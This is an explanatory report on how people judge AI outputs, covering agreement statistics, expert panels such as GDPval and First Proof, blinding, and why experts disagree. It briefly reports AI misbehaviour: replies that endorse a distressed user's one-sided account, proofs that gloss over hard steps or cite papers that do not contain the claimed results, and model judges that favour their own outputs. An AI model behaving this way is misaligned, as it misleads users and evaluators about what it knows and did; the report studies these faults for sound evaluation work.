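# Eliciting human judgements of AI outputs: expert, group and step-by-step procedures

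## What human raters are asked and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge the answers, reports or arguments that an AI system produces. Researchers and developers rely on it where no answer key exists, as with a page of medical advice, which somebody has to read to decide whether it is correct and good. The people who judge are called raters, and each thing they judge is an item, which may be a whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a pair of answers. Some raters are domain experts, with professional training or experience in the subject, and others are lay people. Judgements may come from experts alone, from groups that follow set rules, or from individuals who work through an output in prescribed steps.

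Suppose a patient with reduced kidney function asks a chatbot how to take a newly prescribed drug. Nineteen of the answer's twenty sentences are accurate and clear, but the twelfth gives the dose for someone with healthy kidneys, which is twice what this patient can safely take. Real chatbots make similar errors. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, which covers five models on HIV drugs, records an answer that put two hours between rilpivirine and an antacid, although clinical guidelines require four. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found that answers for geriatric patients got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose.

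A pharmacist reading the twenty sentences would probably check the dose against memory or a drug reference and reject the answer, though she might skim and miss the error because the rest reads well. Five raters under a voting rule would each judge the answer alone, and if only one of them noticed the wrong dose, the other four would outvote her. If they exchanged reasons and voted again, she could show the others the right figure, but they could also talk her out of it. A rater following set steps would take one sentence at a time, look up every number, and mark the twelfth sentence wrong. Even this can fail, because a dosage error can fall between sentences, as Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn in *CQA-Eval*, a study of how physicians rate medical answers. For example, one sentence might give the strength of a tablet and another the number of tablets, when only the total dose would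 be dangerous.

### Ratings, verdicts, comparisons and probabilities

A rating places an item on a scale. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of 71 health care studies by Yang, Ko and Woo, found that five-point scales and rubrics (lists of criteria) written by the researchers themselves were common, and that panels generally had five raters or fewer. The studies rated accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, but the names and definitions of these criteria varied a good deal. A clearly written answer that gives the wrong dose would rate well on clarity and badly on safety. If raters gave only an overall score of 4 out of 5, readers couldn't tell whether the answer lost a point for clumsy prose or for an overdose. Fine gradations can also add noise. Bologna and colleagues merged their five-point scale into three points because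 separating "agree" from "partially agree" added variability but no value.

A verdict labels an item correct or incorrect, sometimes with a third option for "uncertain". For a long answer, it needs a rule for combining judgements of the parts. When Bologna and colleagues turned sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole answer, they counted the answer as incorrect if any sentence was. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) used both a verdict and a rating. Three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 questions. All three gave the same verdict on the accuracy of the supplied answer in 66.7% of cases, and the same one-to-five score for the quality of the question in 56.7%. The gap does not prove that verdicts are the easier judgement, because a five-point scale offers more ways to differ.

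In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs, usually without knowing where either came from. Raters don't have to decide what a 4 means on a rating scale. However, the result is only relative, so the preferred answer can still be dangerous, for example if both answers give the wrong drug dose.

A rater can also state a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct. Unlike a simple verdict, a probability records how sure the rater is, and researchers can score it if they later learn whether the answer was correct. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). If the answer is wrong, a rater who said 70% receives a penalty of 0.49, one who said 50% receives 0.25, and one who said 10% receives 0.01.

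### Reliability and validity

Whatever form the judgements take, how useful they are depends on both their reliability and their validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Validity is how far judgements match what they are supposed to measure, such as factual correctness. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) defines reliability as agreement between raters and validity as agreement between a rater and a gold standard. The terms are used differently across fields. Yang and colleagues, for example, use "reliability" for the trustworthiness of the chatbot's answers.

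Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, shows that measurements can be consistent but wrong, using the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Averaging over more raters reduces random error, such as a lapse of attention that makes one rater skip the twelfth sentence, because such errors differ from rater to rater. It doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share, which is like the thermometer's constant error. If they all learned the dose from the same outdated handbook, fifty raters would be as likely as five to pass the answer, and their agreement would still be high.

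In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 lay participants to judge replies to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's replies into high and low accuracy. The participants rated the low-accuracy replies about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. Recruiting more participants would have given a more precise estimate of the average rating, but that average would still have been mistaken.

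Experts may share biases too. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians rated the correctness of short answers written by other physicians. The average was 0.78 out of 1 when they rated each answer as a whole, and 0.99 when they rated sentences one at a time. The gaps were much smaller for the longer answers from language models. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and polish for correctness, though the experiment did not vary length separately. Changing the form of the question clearly affected the scores of the physicians' answers far more than those of the models' answers.

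### Precision and recall

Raters who look for errors can flag sound material or miss errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the rater flags. A rater who flags five of the twenty sentences, including the only error, the wrong dose, has a precision of one in five and perfect recall. A rater who flags nothing has a recall of zero but classifies 19 of the 20 sentences correctly, compared with 16 for the first rater. Accuracy therefore ranks the second rater higher, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about the patient.

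Precision is fairly easy to measure because someone only has to review the flags. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the errors, and one way to get one is to plant them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both for an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers reviewed the program's 316 flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The program caught 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. This recall figure applies to mistakes like the planted ones, and naturally occurring mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

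The same design also works on people. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, which puts recall at roughly a quarter to a third.

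Raters can usually catch more errors by being more suspicious, but they then also reject more correct outputs. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected annotations made by an AI. Those who disliked AI fixed more of the errors than those who liked it, but also changed more annotations that were right. The sceptics were more accurate overall in this task.

Researchers also use precision and recall when the true errors are unknown, treating one group's marks as the reference for another's. They often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which in this case measures how closely the groups agree but doesn't show which group is right. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two groups marking errors in the same AI-written summaries. F1 between the groups reached 0.20 at best when both the location and the type of error had to match, and 0.34 when the marked locations only had to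 overlap.

### Cohen's kappa and the effect of rare errors

Two raters who call nearly everything correct will agree nearly all the time, even if neither has read the text. Teaching notes from the University of York give the arithmetic for raters who each label 80% of cases "appropriate" at random: they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes this chance agreement out:

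κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

When two raters agree on 92 of 100 answers, their kappa depends on how common errors are. If errors are rare, both raters might call 90 answers correct and 2 wrong, and each might call 4 of the 8 disputed answers wrong. Each rater has then called 94 answers correct and 6 wrong, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If errors are common, the raters might agree that 46 answers are correct and 46 are wrong, and split the other 8 in the same way. Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is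 0.84.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct / both say wrong / split | 90 / 2 / 8 | 46 / 46 / 8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on "wrong" | 0.33 | 0.92 |

The raw figure of 92% means different things in the two columns because the raters agreed on different kinds of answers. When errors are rare, almost all the agreement is on answers that neither rater marked "wrong". At least one rater marked ten answers "wrong", but both raters did so for only two of them. That is still better than guessing, which would have produced a shared "wrong" on fewer than one answer in the hundred, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wants dangerous doses found.

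Published evaluations regularly report high raw agreement alongside low kappa. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored the quality of medical conversations. On one criterion, 97.05% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01. Over 90% of the conversations had received full marks, so the agreement expected by chance was high, and a few differences were enough to bring actual agreement down to that level.

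Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the main objection: raters may call most cases positive because they correctly see that most are positive, but the formula treats the resulting agreement as chance. Two popular substitutes estimate chance agreement differently. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, equals 2p_o − 1, which fixes chance agreement at one half. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate that shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both PABAK and AC1 but omits kappa because the study's labels are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) instead uses kappa because skewed labels were expected, describing it as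 robust to imbalance.

The substitutes answer the objection but can hide disagreement about the rare category. AC1 is higher for the raters with rare errors (0.91) than for the raters with common errors (0.84), although the raters with rare errors matched on only a third of their "wrong" verdicts. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, shows the same pattern (0.91 against 0.85). A better remedy is to report agreement on the two categories separately, which Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990 and Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe. For "wrong", this means doubling the number of shared "wrong" verdicts and dividing by the total number of "wrong" verdicts from both raters, 4 / 12 = 0.33, which equals the F1 between the two raters. Printing the counts is better still, because readers can work out any of these figures from them.

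### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 can count for less than one between 1 and 5. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls alpha the default for messy data from many annotators. Alpha still has the problem with rare errors that *Measuring agreement among several raters* finds in all measures of the kappa type.

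For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. One version measures only consistency, and another measures absolute agreement. Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The second rater's scores are always two points higher, so the consistency ICC is 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.33. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. The comparison can't detect leniency that all raters share, since this produces no gap.

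Many papers interpret the ICC using a guideline by Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* quotes: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. These labels can mislead when all the answers in a sample are about equally good. There is then little real variation to detect, so the ICC will be low even when the raters differ by very little.

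### Reference standards made of human judgements

Because these coefficients only compare raters with each other, they don't show whether the raters are right. To check that, researchers need a reference standard, a set of judgements they treat as correct. Planted errors provide one that doesn't depend on the raters. For open-ended answers, the standard often consists of other people's judgements, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

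Shekar and colleagues asked four physicians whether each AI reply was accurate, scoring "yes" as 3 points, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 1. Replies that totalled 10 or more points went into the high-accuracy group. The paper's written description of this group is stricter, because it requires that no physician answered "no". A reply with three "yes" votes and one "no" scores exactly 10, so it meets the points threshold but not the written description. A reply would likely get these votes if only one physician noticed a wrong dose.

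Some studies compare raters' judgements with those of a better trained group. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters scored every item, and all three agreed 81% of the time. On 210 items that a separate, more experienced team had also labelled, the raters' accuracy against that team's labels averaged 91%. This comparison is more informative than agreement alone, but both groups used the same guidelines, so raters who followed a mistaken guideline would be counted as accurate.

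These limits matter more when the panel's answers are used to test a model, because the panel's errors are then scored as correct. If the panel let the wrong dose through, a model that catches the error scores lower than one that misses it. Agreement with the panel therefore cannot show that a model judges better than the panel does.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three software engineering benchmarks for LLM judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people. Researchers usually merge the human ratings of an item into one pooled label, such as the median. He and colleagues call the belief that this label is the uniquely correct answer the "ground-truth illusion". Comparisons with a pooled label can make an LLM judge appear to agree with people better than people agree with one another. On the messages where six raters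 disagreed most about how well a programmer had explained a change, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at an alpha of 0.63, while the raters agreed with one another at only 0.40. This comparison favours GPT-4 because a median is steadier than any one person's scores. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

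Selecting only the disputed items creates a second distortion, because the raters whose disagreements defined the set are bound to score badly on it. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. A test by He and colleagues then put a held-out person in the model's place and used the disagreement between the other two raters to decide which summaries counted as disputed. That person also beat the baseline, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Over all items, the best model judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, though the shortfall was not statistically significant for code readability. Showing that a model judges better than people requires a standard that those people did not set, such as planted errors or, in medical cases, what later happened to the patient.

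## Judgement by domain experts

Domain experts can catch errors that lay raters lack the knowledge to notice, such as the wrong dose for a patient with weak kidneys. But they don't always do so, and in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, most physicians failed to adequately correct errors in AI-drafted replies. The quality of their judgements depends largely on how an evaluation's organisers choose and prepare the experts, and on how much of an output the experts can check.

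### Choosing and preparing the experts

In September 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional office work, and hired working professionals to grade the results. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, accountants and film editors. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's work in response, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. OpenAI used a subset of 220 tasks for grading. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete each of these.

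For GDPval, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years of experience, a record of recognition and promotion, and a work history in the relevant occupation and sector, as defined by O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks, and the average expert had 14 years of experience. OpenAI then recruited additional professionals from the relevant occupations as graders.

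Occupation is too broad a category for choosing judges of research, because a mathematician from another field may not know whether a step in a proof is standard. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems in mathematics, asked each problem's author to suggest referees who knew the field. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used 30 referees for the ten problems of June 2026, three per problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of proposals for AI safety research, relied on ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in that field. Some rated proposals outside their specialities, and the study recommends that future projects match raters to narrower areas.

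Experts also need to know what the labels mean. First Proof's referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. Some asked the editors how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing the error, and to call the revision minor if they would trust the fix without reviewing it.

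GDPval's experts saw a request, its reference files and two or more deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and wrote detailed justifications, which showed that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the human professional mostly because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Developers would fix these faults in different ways, and could not have distinguished them from the rankings alone.

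### Hiding which output came from a model

Graders who know that a model produced a deliverable may mark it down because they dislike AI, or grade it generously because they expect the model to do well. Blinding hides the source so that graders can judge only the work. GDPval's graders saw unlabelled deliverables, and OpenAI removed model names from the files.

Graders could still identify a model by its style. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. There were probably other clues, such as the stray black squares that appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs until the researchers changed its instructions. A grader who had seen a few of these PDFs could have learned to recognise others.

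Rewriting every deliverable in a uniform style would hide such clues, but it would also change what the graders were supposed to judge. Clients care how a report is laid out, and GDPval's experts took structure, style and format into account. OpenAI therefore left style and content unchanged and accepted imperfect blinding.

Researchers can find out how far blinding has failed by asking raters to guess the source. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) reports a similar test on replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people in distress. The model wrote as a friend, as a therapist, or with no instructions about its role. Lay raters who weren't told the role identified it 48% of the time, against 33% expected by chance, mainly because they recognised the therapist. Such a result shows that raters had information that could have biased their scores, though it doesn't prove that it did.

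Blinding also protects against different biases in different studies. GDPval hid which deliverable came from a person. First Proof's referees knew that they were grading AI solutions, but the solutions carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. The names kept referees from favouring one company's system over another's, but could not remove a general prejudice for or against AI.

### What agreement between GDPval's graders means

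OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, which gave nine comparisons per task and model. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the work from scratch. Even with this much effort, agreement between the experts was 71%.

This figure gives partial credit for near misses. A grader's score is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between scores H₁ and H₂ is then

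A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over pairs of graders, samples and models. Two experts who pick different winners contribute 0, but an expert who calls a tie agrees by half with anyone who picks a winner.

The 71% also includes agreement by chance. Graders who tossed a coin between the two deliverables would reach 50%, and graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would reach 56%. Chance agreement is higher when a model is clearly weak. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who assigned wins at random at that rate and never called a tie would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models and attribute this to their work being easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the effect could be chance. They considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha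 can handle ordered scores and would have helped to separate the two explanations.

In a follow-up, OpenAI took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad the failure was. In about 23% of ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work better than the human's, which shows how uncertain a single verdict is. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of the time they rated it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic. A "loss" could therefore mean anything from a slightly less helpful report to advice that might injure someone.

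OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with one another. That gap is an average, and the grader agreed with the experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own outputs. OpenAI also said the grader could not score 12 of the 220 tasks, for instance because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method.

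In the first *GDPval* results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A later conference poster on *GDPval* gives a figure of roughly 74% for the top model. Since the experts agreed less about stronger models, the 71% agreement may not hold for newer ones.

### Expert and lay ratings of emotional support

Comparing experts with lay people on the same outputs is the most direct way to see what expertise adds. Chi and colleagues did this with model replies to Reddit posts by people in distress who were venting or asking for advice. They defined nine behaviours and grouped them into three factors. "Soothe" covers comfort and reassurance, and "Reframe" covers offering another way to see the situation. "Endorse" covers agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame, as well as intensifying the emotion. A reply might both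 soothe and endorse, for example by comforting someone after an argument and agreeing that their sister was cruel, although the model has only the user's account.

Two raters with clinical training coded 60 replies. Separately, 94 lay adults rated 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people rating each reply. Raters marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, how strong it was. To test the lay raters, Chi and colleagues counted how many of the instances that both experts had marked as present were also marked by a majority of the lay raters.

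| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of a single lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average against expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Expert-confirmed instances that the lay majority found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Expert-confirmed absences that the lay majority recognised | 59% | 80% | 86% |

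Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The lay raters saw soothing almost everywhere, including in many places where both experts said there was none. They missed endorsement much more often, finding 18 of 30 confirmed instances. Chi and colleagues had used two LLM judges on about 9,000 replies and found that the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist. Yet the lay raters gave the friend 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist 2.78, a difference too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. A developer who chose between the two by asking users which was more helpful would not learn that the friend endorsed more and reframed less.

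The experts' agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), so they are an unreliable standard for the behaviour on which they seem to add most. Counting only the instances that both experts marked partly addresses this, because it keeps the clearer cases, but a third expert might still have missed some of the 30. The average lay score also matched the average expert score on endorsement about as well as one expert matched the other (0.41 against 0.40). Averaging favours the lay raters here, but the comparison suggests that several lay people together pick up a good part of what a single noisy lay rater misses. The lay raters also worked from simplified instructions, so clinical training may not account for the whole difference.

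The study shows more clearly that experts and users judge different things. Lay raters can sensibly judge whether a reply feels helpful, but they are poor judges of whether it encourages someone to hold on to a one-sided view of a quarrel. Similarly, the lay participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues were poor judges of whether medical advice was accurate.

### Checking AI mathematics

Experts can judge an output better when it contains everything they need to verify it. A mathematical proof comes close, because a reader with the right background can check each step.

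Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that a group of external mathematicians also checked it.

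Nine mathematicians then published their own version of the proof, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which shortened and simplified the argument and made it somewhat more general. This is a more demanding check than reading and approving, because it is hard to simplify or extend an argument without understanding why it works. They worked from an AI proof whose mathematics the model had produced in one attempt and whose writing people had then improved with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

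According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI solicited this companion paper. Letting a company choose the people who assess its product would be a serious weakness in most evaluations, but it matters less here because any other mathematician can check the published proof for gaps. Nobody can check the experts' opinions of the result's importance in the same way. For example, several of those OpenAI consulted said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample.

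First Proof uses expert checking as a routine procedure. In its second batch, four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Each solution went to two or three referees, who met at Harvard for two days. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgements, and an editorial board combined their recommendations into one verdict. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

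The referees found faults that a comparison with the known answer would have missed. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes claiming that a key point followed from "standard arguments". Pages of careful routine work can make a solution look more rigorous to a referee than it is. Some solutions also attributed results to papers that did not contain them. In a more obvious failure, one system tried to prove that the answer to a problem was negative when it was positive, and both referees rejected the solution.

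Even in mathematics, a verdict depends on what the organisers ask. In First Proof, one solution to a geometry problem followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, line by line in places and reused its terminology and labels without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human who did that. The solution received "minor revisions" because First Proof's rules did not allow a comprehensible and correct solution to be rated lower, however bad its citations. Someone who saw only that verdict would not know whether the solution had a small mathematical gap or a serious attribution problem.

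First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) avoided this by asking about 30 referees to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that 0.5 or more counted as correct. Negative scores gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no good answer. Siege, a system from Anthropic, submitted nothing for five problems and scored zero on each.

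The systems did better at solving the problems than at citing sources and explaining their solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, solved nine of the ten problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with four of GPT-6 Astra's, and referees found the exposition generally weak.

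First Proof chose problems with short solutions. In the second batch, the human proofs were at most 8 pages long and the AI solutions at most 12, so a panel could review them in a few days. Longer proofs are harder to check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for a long proof, even though the public assumes that refereeing guarantees it.

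A proof assistant such as Lean can take over this part of the work, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement. Lean has certified a proof of what many regard as the central problem of number theory, before a complete human-readable proof existed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts that people had fixed the meaning of the problem beforehand and confirmed afterwards that the proved statement had exactly that meaning.

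That second check can fall behind when results arrive in bulk. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% had complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

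### Judging research before the results exist

A research proposal gives experts much less to verify. They can check whether it is clear, whether someone has already done the work and whether the method makes sense, but they have to forecast whether the experiment will succeed.

Baig, Joren and Benton measured how far such forecasts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, and assigned four of their ten researchers to each question. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher) and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

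Baig and colleagues tested whether other experts would share a researcher's preference by comparing it with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, it reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, compared with 59% for such judgements before discussion. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way, and more if errors in judgements of the same proposals are correlated.

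The final benchmark keeps only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. It contains 92 pairs, with no proposal in more than ten. On these pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77%, compared with 60% for the best model they tested. Accuracy here means agreement with the confident researcher's preference. No one carried out the proposals to see which was better, and the filter removed the pairs that this researcher found hard to separate.

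Agreement and accuracy can differ in either direction. Suppose two researchers each pick the truly better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Agreement of 77% would then imply that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would imply 62%. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief about which methods will work, they could agree 77% of the time and be right much less often. All ten came from a single fellowship programme and a single research centre, so some shared beliefs are likely.

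Recordings of the discussions show which disagreements experts could have settled on the spot. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful second reading or a literature search can fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment can settle. In a further 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and might go on disagreeing even after seeing experimental results.

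Other studies compare judgements of proposals with what the research community later did or thought. *SoundnessBench*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), contains 1,099 research proposals with labels derived from reviewers' assessments, and experts judged 327 of them from the proposal alone. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), language models read the literature up to 2025 and proposed new projects, which experts compared blind with work that people published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, which is itself a forecast by the experts. The comparison probably favours people, because many human projects that failed never became papers, while the AI proposals were not filtered in this way.

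A stronger test is to carry out the ideas and have experts rate them again. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had people carry out ideas from both sources, and reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which erased the AI ideas' earlier lead. The second round still relied on expert opinion, but the experts now had results to examine.

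## Why experts disagree about the same output

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, but that figure doesn't show why they disagreed the other 29%. Two pharmacists might give different verdicts on the same drug advice for at least four reasons. One may have overlooked a wrong dose. If the patient's message didn't mention kidney disease, one may have pictured a patient with healthy kidneys and the other an elderly patient with weak ones. They may have been asked to rate "completeness" and taken the word to mean different things. Or they may have read everything the same way and still disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend doses at all.

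| Source of disagreement | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A rater changes the verdict when the same item comes back later | Repeat the rating, or average several raters |
| Missing information | Disagreement falls when organisers add the missing facts | Supply the facts, or tell raters what to assume |
| Vague instructions | Raters explain a criterion differently, and agree more once someone rewords it | Rewrite the criterion and practise on examples |
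| Different professional standards | Raters agree on what the output says and what the criterion means, but keep to different verdicts and can give reasons | Choose a standard openly, or report results under each one |

One round of ratings is rarely enough to tell why experts disagree. A rater who always scores low may have high professional standards, or may interpret the scale differently from everyone else.

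### Slips and missing information

Organisers have to show raters the same item twice to measure slips. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a chatbot's response met a written criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had only two raters.

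Other physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When only the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question if they know the patient's situation.

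Adding a patient's age or kidney function to a question might remove some disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas did not add such details to the questions and collect new ratings to test this, and questions with gaps may differ from the others in other ways. The tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines slips in rating with physicians' individual reactions to particular responses. No physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two.

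### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that mental health experts disagree about the same output mainly because their professional standards differ. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and substance use. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

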